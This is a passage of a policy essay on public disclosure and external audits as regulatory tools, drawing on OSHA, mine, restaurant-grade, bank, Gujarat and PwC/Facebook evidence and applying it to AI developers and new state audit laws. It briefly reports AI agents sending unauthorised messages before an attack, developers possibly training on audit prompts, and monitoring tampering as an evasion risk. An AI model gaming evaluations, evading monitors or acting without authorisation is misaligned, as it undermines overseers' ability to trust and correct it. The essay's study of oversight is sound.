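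Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve what one press release did, because a single release reaches many employers. In slides from 2022, Johnson reports that facilities within 50 kilometres improved about three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. If there were 280 such facilities, one release would be equivalent to 210 inspections. The 2017 draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40, so the exact number depends heavily on how one counts.

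Employers improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, probably because workers with bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions. A press release also reminds managers that OSHA exists and issues fines, which may account for some of the effect. But fear of OSHA alone would not explain why unions made such a difference.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

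Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that safety citations and injuries fell at these owners' mines relative to mines whose owners did not have to include the records.

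In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Woody reports the estimates from the working paper, which covered 151 registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. The mines also became less productive, as we would expect if they had slowed down to work more safely. The comparison assumes that both groups of mines would have followed the same trend without the law. This is a stronger assumption than Johnson's, because companies that register with the SEC differ in many ways from those that don't.

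Christensen and colleagues think the law worked by making investors more aware of safety, citing stock prices and mutual funds' holdings as evidence. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, found that a company lost an average of 0.39 percent of its value when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face an immediate threat. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million.

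Ordinary customers also respond to how prominently information is displayed. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

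Few iPhone owners will read a developer's safety framework. Apple could put a short record of confirmed safety violations beside the download button, where parents choosing an app would see it. The mining study suggests that this could change developers' behaviour even if every entry were already public.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects of the new cards:

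- Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more revenue than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

The third result, the fall in illness, was the most important, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and the United Kingdom, later adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited this result.

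Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader used Jin and Leslie's study to plan a randomised trial near Seattle, then reexamined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data, which had covered 1995 to 1999, to cover 1983 to 2009, and collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the original study began. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch.

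The outbreak was already subsiding when restaurant grade cards appeared in Los Angeles in January 1998. It followed almost the same course in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
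| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 cases fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in Orange County. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grade cards that year. The estimated benefit there was about the same, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy, so the model had evidently been measuring the end of the outbreak.

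They also found a fault in the model itself. Jin and Leslie had two comparisons, one with other places and one with other illnesses. A full version of this method calculates:

(change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles − change in food-borne illness elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change in other digestive illness elsewhere)

Admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17 percent in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, and admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 percent in both. The full calculation therefore gives an effect close to zero. The original model instead assumed that both kinds of illness followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. This averaged the fall and the rise there, and produced an apparent benefit of about 24 percent from the same data.

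When Ho and colleagues corrected only the formula, keeping the original years, illnesses and statewide comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory cards shrank from about 27 percent to 18 percent. The estimate became statistically indistinguishable from zero only when they also accounted for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its southern neighbours or by adding another common infection, campylobacter, to reduce salmonella's influence on the total.

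In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such a wide effect was implausible across ten counties and 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, the model's estimates showed the same benefit across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

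Ho and colleagues make the stronger case, but they have not shown that grade cards do nothing for health. Their corrected estimate of the effect in the original years is zero, with a margin of error that runs from a fall in admissions of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. They also did not reexamine the effects on scores and revenue. The cards may well have made customers care about grades and made restaurants try to earn better ones, even though no one has been able to show that fewer people fell ill.

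Grades can also be unreliable. Ho's earlier study *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that large differences among New York's inspectors undermined the grades. AI rankings can mislead too, since a developer can rise in them just by adding detail to its framework.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The most important case against publicity is bank supervision, where regulators correct problems confidentially as a matter of policy. Supervisors tell an American bank what is wrong and when to fix it, and the law generally forbids the bank to reveal what they said. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review that April. In late 2021, supervisors had criticised the bank's preparations for sudden withdrawals. Depositors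 withdrew more than $40 billion in one day before it closed.

The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also criticised the supervisors, who had underestimated some of the problems and failed to make the bank fix others quickly enough. Supervisors had far more power over Silicon Valley Bank than Apple had over xAI, because they could demand internal records, restrict the bank's business and impose penalties. Their private pressure still failed, and customers could not see that it was failing.

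Defenders of secrecy argue that publishing the findings could have destroyed the bank sooner. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and puts the rest into loans and bonds, which it may have to sell at a loss if too many customers withdraw their money at once. Customers who wait may lose any money above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, so even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has reason to withdraw early if she expects others to panic. A published warning could make the bank collapse within a week over a fault it had a year to fix, and could frighten customers of healthy banks as well.

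The strongest argument for confidentiality in any of these industries is that publishing a bank's problems could cause the very run that supervisors are trying to prevent. The argument is less persuasive for Silicon Valley Bank, where secrecy did not stop the run and may have made it worse. The bank was better able to pay departing depositors in late 2021, before interest rates rose and its bonds lost much of their value. But nobody can know what would have happened if the findings had been published then, and one bank's failure is not enough to tell whether secrecy has prevented other runs.

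The bank had already published some of the worst news. By the end of 2022, its accounts showed that the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' entire stake. Most depositors still stayed until March. As with the mines, publishing the information had little effect until people paid attention to it.

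The argument about runs mostly doesn't apply to AI. If half of Grok's users left after reading that its image filter was broken, their leaving wouldn't make the broken filter more dangerous to anyone else. The nearest equivalent to causing a run is publishing instructions that help attackers, and developers can leave those out, as software companies do.

### When is silence bad news?

If customers assumed the worst about every developer that published nothing, the law would hardly need to require disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this could happen. Suppose each developer knows its own safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and can prove it for free. Customers at first assume that a silent developer has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 then has a reason to publish. The silent ones now average 25, so every developer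 above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can safely assume the worst about any developer that stays silent.

Los Angeles offers some support for this theory. In some cities in the county, restaurants could choose whether to display their grade cards, and Jin and Leslie found that scores in those cities improved nearly as much as where display was compulsory. However, those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. They also had an official grade that any customer would believe.

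The theory depends on developers being able to prove their scores for free, as Jin and Leslie point out. In the example, suppose that proving a score costs a developer as much as losing 10 points. A developer with a score of 15 would end up with 5 if it published, while customers who know about the cost would rate a silent developer at 10. Every developer below 20 then stays silent, and customers cannot tell a 19 from a 1. If proof is impossible, a developer with a score of 5 can simply claim 95. Sensible customers then ignore all such claims, including the true ones, and a careful developer gains nothing by reporting its score.

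Customers also have to notice when a developer discloses nothing. Suppose half of them don't notice, and assume that a silent developer deserves 50. The worst third of developers will then do better by saying nothing, even if proof is free. Customers may also notice the silence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary restaurant grades, finds that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grade cards, while weaker As and stronger Bs displayed theirs to stand out. A customer who avoided every restaurant without a card would therefore have missed some of the cleanest kitchens.

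Private commitments make silence even harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know there is anything to disclose. Until April, the public did not know that Apple had found Grok in breach of its rules, so it had no reason to read anything into Apple's silence about the app. By contrast, xAI had promised to share test results, so readers noticed when it released Grok 4 without a system card. If a law specifies what a developer must publish and when, outsiders can easily spot silence, even before anyone imposes a fine.

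### What carries over to AI

OSHA inspectors can count missing guardrails, and hospitals can count injuries, using standards that employers already know. Some AI failures are just as easy to count. An independent tester could send Grok the same 1,000 requests to undress people in photographs each month, publish how many it fulfilled, and issue a press release whenever the number exceeded a set limit. Publicity is therefore well suited to this harm, which Apple dealt with in private and California's SB 53 does not cover.

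The risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to measure. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 45 percent a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going five years without one, so a clean record would prove little. Regulators have to rely on indirect measures, such as how well a model answers biology questions, and developers may learn to do well on these measures without reducing the risk. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie similarly thought health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor.

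Employers responded to OSHA's press releases where their workers could put pressure on them. Engineers at AI companies have this kind of power because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Large business customers have it too. The women whose photographs Grok altered do not, since many were never xAI's customers and could not hurt it by leaving. Publicity helps them only if someone else, such as a regulator or an app store, acts on it. In this respect, Apple's power over xAI is more useful alongside public reporting than as a replacement for it.

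Johnson's result also concerns violations that government inspectors found themselves. If the public learned only of failures that developers chose to report, publicity would shame the most honest developers. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Publicity about AI failures would be fairer, and probably more effective, if outsiders could also find the failures that developers do not report.

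## What can an external audit establish?

An external audit can establish whether a developer kept a specific promise, even if most of the evidence stays private. It can't show that a product is safe in every way, and it can mislead people when the company being audited controls the auditor. In one Indian state, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal.

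### Auditing a promise about Grok

Suppose xAI had promised Apple that Grok would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests to sexualise a photograph of a real person. An auditor could check this promise as follows:

1. The auditor and xAI agree on the scope, which might be the image and video tools in the Grok app, on the website and on X.
2. Before any testing, the auditor writes down the criteria, including what counts as a sexualised image and how many failures would break the promise.
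3. xAI gives the auditor access to the product without the usual limits on use, to its records of past failures, and to the staff who run the filters.
4. The auditor tests Grok with requests that xAI has never seen, and checks that the version under test is the one the public uses.
5. The auditor writes up the findings. xAI can correct factual errors and put its objections on record, but it can't rewrite the conclusion.
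6. xAI repairs the faults, and the auditor tests again, both then and after each major change to the model.
7. The auditor publishes an opinion on whether xAI kept its promise, along with the scope, the criteria and the level of confidence. The requests that got past the filters stay private.

Most of these steps follow the auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, which also includes some precautions. xAI would have to agree not to train Grok on the test requests, because Grok might otherwise learn to refuse those requests and few others. The auditor could include distinctive text among the requests that would later show whether xAI had trained on them. If xAI withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from that.

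Anthropic has already tried a small external audit by showing METR an unredacted safety document. METR could then say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. The same kind of check would be useful for the redactions that California's SB 53 allows.

The criteria determine how much testing the auditor has to do. If Grok refused 300 requests in a row, the auditor could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 1 percent. The auditor would need about 3,000 refusals in a row to show that the rate was below one in 1,000, because a model that failed once in 1,000 attempts on average would have only a 5 percent chance of such a run. That result would apply only to requests like those in the test, so the auditor would also have to reword the requests, as Grok's users did.

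A good audit would include red teaming, but a red team that gets past a filter shows only that the filter can fail, not how often it does. A team that finds nothing may just have lacked time or imagination. Red teams also don't usually check whether managers followed the company's own rules before releasing a model.

An app store reviews a product to decide whether to distribute it, so Apple could reject Grok. An auditor could not have done that. An auditor's job is to give outsiders a conclusion they can use.

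### Factories that chose their own auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed how auditors got their work and their pay:

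- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish them.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements indicated that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal.

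Emissions at plants with the new kind of audit then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest average change compared with how much plants differed from one another. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop, presumably because their managers expected the regulator to act once it had truthful reports.

The experiment shows that auditors can learn to tell a regulator the truth when the company they examine no longer controls their income. The researchers made several changes at once, however, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat visits or the pay. The audits went to the regulator, so the experiment also didn't test the effect of publicity.

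An AI regulator could copy most of this design. A second team could send Grok the same requests a week later and compare the results, if xAI kept a copy of the version the first team tested. An audit of whether a company's catastrophic risks are "acceptable" would be harder to repeat, because two competent auditors could disagree in good faith.

### What PwC concluded about Facebook

An auditor can also give a reassuring answer to the wrong question. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. Facebook used PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms.

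PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which the FTC released the year after PwC wrote it, covers the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC examined Facebook management's assertion that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme, and judged it against criteria specific to Facebook. PwC described its methods for the previous assessment as inquiry, observation and inspection, meaning that its staff asked questions, watched people work and looked at documents.

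PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report through a records request. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. EPIC dates this to between 2014 and 2016, which overlaps with the period PwC assessed.

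In PwC's defence, it offered "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, and controls can work as management describes them while still allowing too much. At a Senate hearing in 2018, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto objected that Facebook had buried users' consent in its privacy settings. An assessor could confirm that all those settings worked and never check whether users could find them. The choice of criteria therefore matters a great deal, and a company shouldn't be left to write its own.

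Because of the redactions and the "highly confidential" label on the full report, outsiders could not easily tell whether PwC had missed the problem or had never had to look for it. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC could not complete its next assessment, but said it would have found that the controls were not effective enough. By then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating Facebook.

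A new settlement in 2020 brought in another assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti. Protiviti (2021) addressed its first report to Facebook's chief privacy officer, with a copy to the company's independent privacy committee. The public version was again heavily redacted. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed was removed. That number seems unlikely to have revealed anything secret, and readers needed it to judge how thorough the assessment was.

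### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit of a leading AI developer an AI Assurance Level from 1 to 4, so that readers know how much the auditor might have missed. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Time | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with a limited set of internal documents | Faults in other systems, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
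| 2 | Several months or more | Key systems, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

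The paper recommends level 1 audits for all frontier AI developers and, in the near term, level 2 audits for those with the most advanced models. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. In January it predicted that level 2 would be practical by mid-2026, given enough investment. It described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, and suggests that level 4 audits might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

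A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so a level 1 audit is poorly suited to checking a company with a strong motive to hide something. It can still catch a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious mismatch between a company's policies and its documents.

Even an accurate audit can mislead readers if it covers too little. An auditor might show that a company's main product is safe while another product with fewer safeguards causes harm. In late January, for example, an audit of Grok's public account on X would have missed the worse failures in the standalone app. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including models that only its staff can use.

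They would also cover far more kinds of harm than SB 53 does. Their list of misuses includes non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under their proposal, an auditor could have examined Grok's image filter as part of an ordinary safety audit, without anyone having to argue that the images were a catastrophe.

Developers could still fix problems quietly, because the proposal lets them repair faults before the auditor publishes the results. If the auditor's published opinion describes only the repaired version, readers won't learn that people were at risk for the previous six months. The auditor could prevent this by stating when each serious fault began and ended.

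### Can enough honest auditors be found?

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2 percent of that revenue. Cost is a stronger objection for start-ups, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some might abandon a product because they could not afford the audit. Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a disadvantage, since their rivals can skip the audit and save the money.

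Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, but it works for the government.

Two hundred specialists may be enough to audit the biggest companies at the lower levels. If a level 2 audit occupied ten of them for six months, they could complete 40 a year. The actual number would be lower, because the same people already test new models before release, and several audits might need the same few experts on biological weapons at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to help. They think broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower levels, though not at the highest.

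If the law requires more audits than competent people can perform, some firms will sell bad ones. But excusing developers when auditors are scarce may let them escape the requirement by not searching very hard. The EU's code of practice, for example, requires signatories to get outside evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors.

Capture is a more serious problem than cost or supply. An auditor with few clients can't afford to lose one, and accountants have worried about this since the collapse of the American energy company Enron. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each, and there are few other frontier developers to sign up.

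Most outside evaluators, like METR and Redwood at OpenAI, work at a developer's invitation and may worry about being invited back. This worry can influence them even under a rule against paying for favourable results.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead. They also want a public body that would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their credentials, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors. It might sometimes have a second auditor repeat the first one's work, which is what the technical staff did in Gujarat.

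The paper doesn't choose among these ways of paying auditors, and says there is little evidence about which works best. Given the Gujarat experiment, a central fund with random assignment is the obvious one to try first. It would need adjusting, because an auditor who knows a lot about chatbots may know little about protecting a model's weights. A regulator could draw at random from a list of auditors qualified for the job.

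Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from a law that required more audits. This is a reason to be careful with their estimates of how much auditing society needs, but a much weaker reason to doubt their warnings about captured auditors, because those warnings would make their work harder to sell.

### The Illinois and California laws

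Illinois became the first US state to require these audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

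Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law sets rules on what auditors can see, what records companies must keep and what they must publish about the results. The publication rules would give the public more information than it first got from PwC's reports on Facebook.

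But the developer retains the auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays them too. Gujarat's original system was also compulsory, and it failed because the audited companies chose and paid their auditors. The penalties may not encourage thorough work either. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs less than the maximum fine for a first violation, while a level 2 audit costs about the same or more. A company that cared only about money would buy the cheapest audit the attorney general would accept.

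The first mandatory audits are more than a year away. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives specialists time to build the necessary expertise. It also notes that the Illinois law, like California's, focuses on the most severe harms, so an auditor could find xAI compliant without testing whether Grok digitally undresses people.

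Audits are voluntary under California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the beginning of 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". A developer that hires one can choose the organisation and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

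The agency must publish its criteria, and each approved organisation must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The act doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. When someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers one reason to get audited, since even an unpublished audit could help them in court.

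The final act is weaker than earlier versions. Amendments in August removed a proposed state commission and the plan for minimum safety standards, according to BSA, a software industry group. BSA welcomed these changes but still thought a single-state framework was premature. Its concern about duplication is reasonable, since Illinois and California could require different qualifications for the same job. The act tries to reduce this problem by requiring the agency to follow existing auditing standards where practicable.

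A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier draft also covered auditors' confidentiality, retaliation against whistleblowers, and auditors whom the company had employed in the previous 12 months, according to LegiList's *AB 1405*. A registry helps customers find out who an auditor is, but a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor listed.

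California may soon go further. If the Legislature adopts the state's November recommendations, officials would see outside testers' unfavorable findings directly, though the public still might not.

### The companies' own pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic said it would let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see much more than a visiting one. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

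Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess also tend to become friendly with them, and some will hope for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited. Embedded evaluators would need that protection more than most auditors. They would also need a written right to publish their conclusions, including a conclusion that the company had denied them evidence. A voluntary pledge leaves the company free to choose the evaluators, negotiate their pay and end the arrangement, unless it gives up those powers in a signed agreement.

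The White House accord has a similar weakness, because each company that signed it would presumably choose and pay its own outside assessor. Sending the results to a board committee could help, since directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a warning. But if the directors ignore the warning too, the public may never hear of it.
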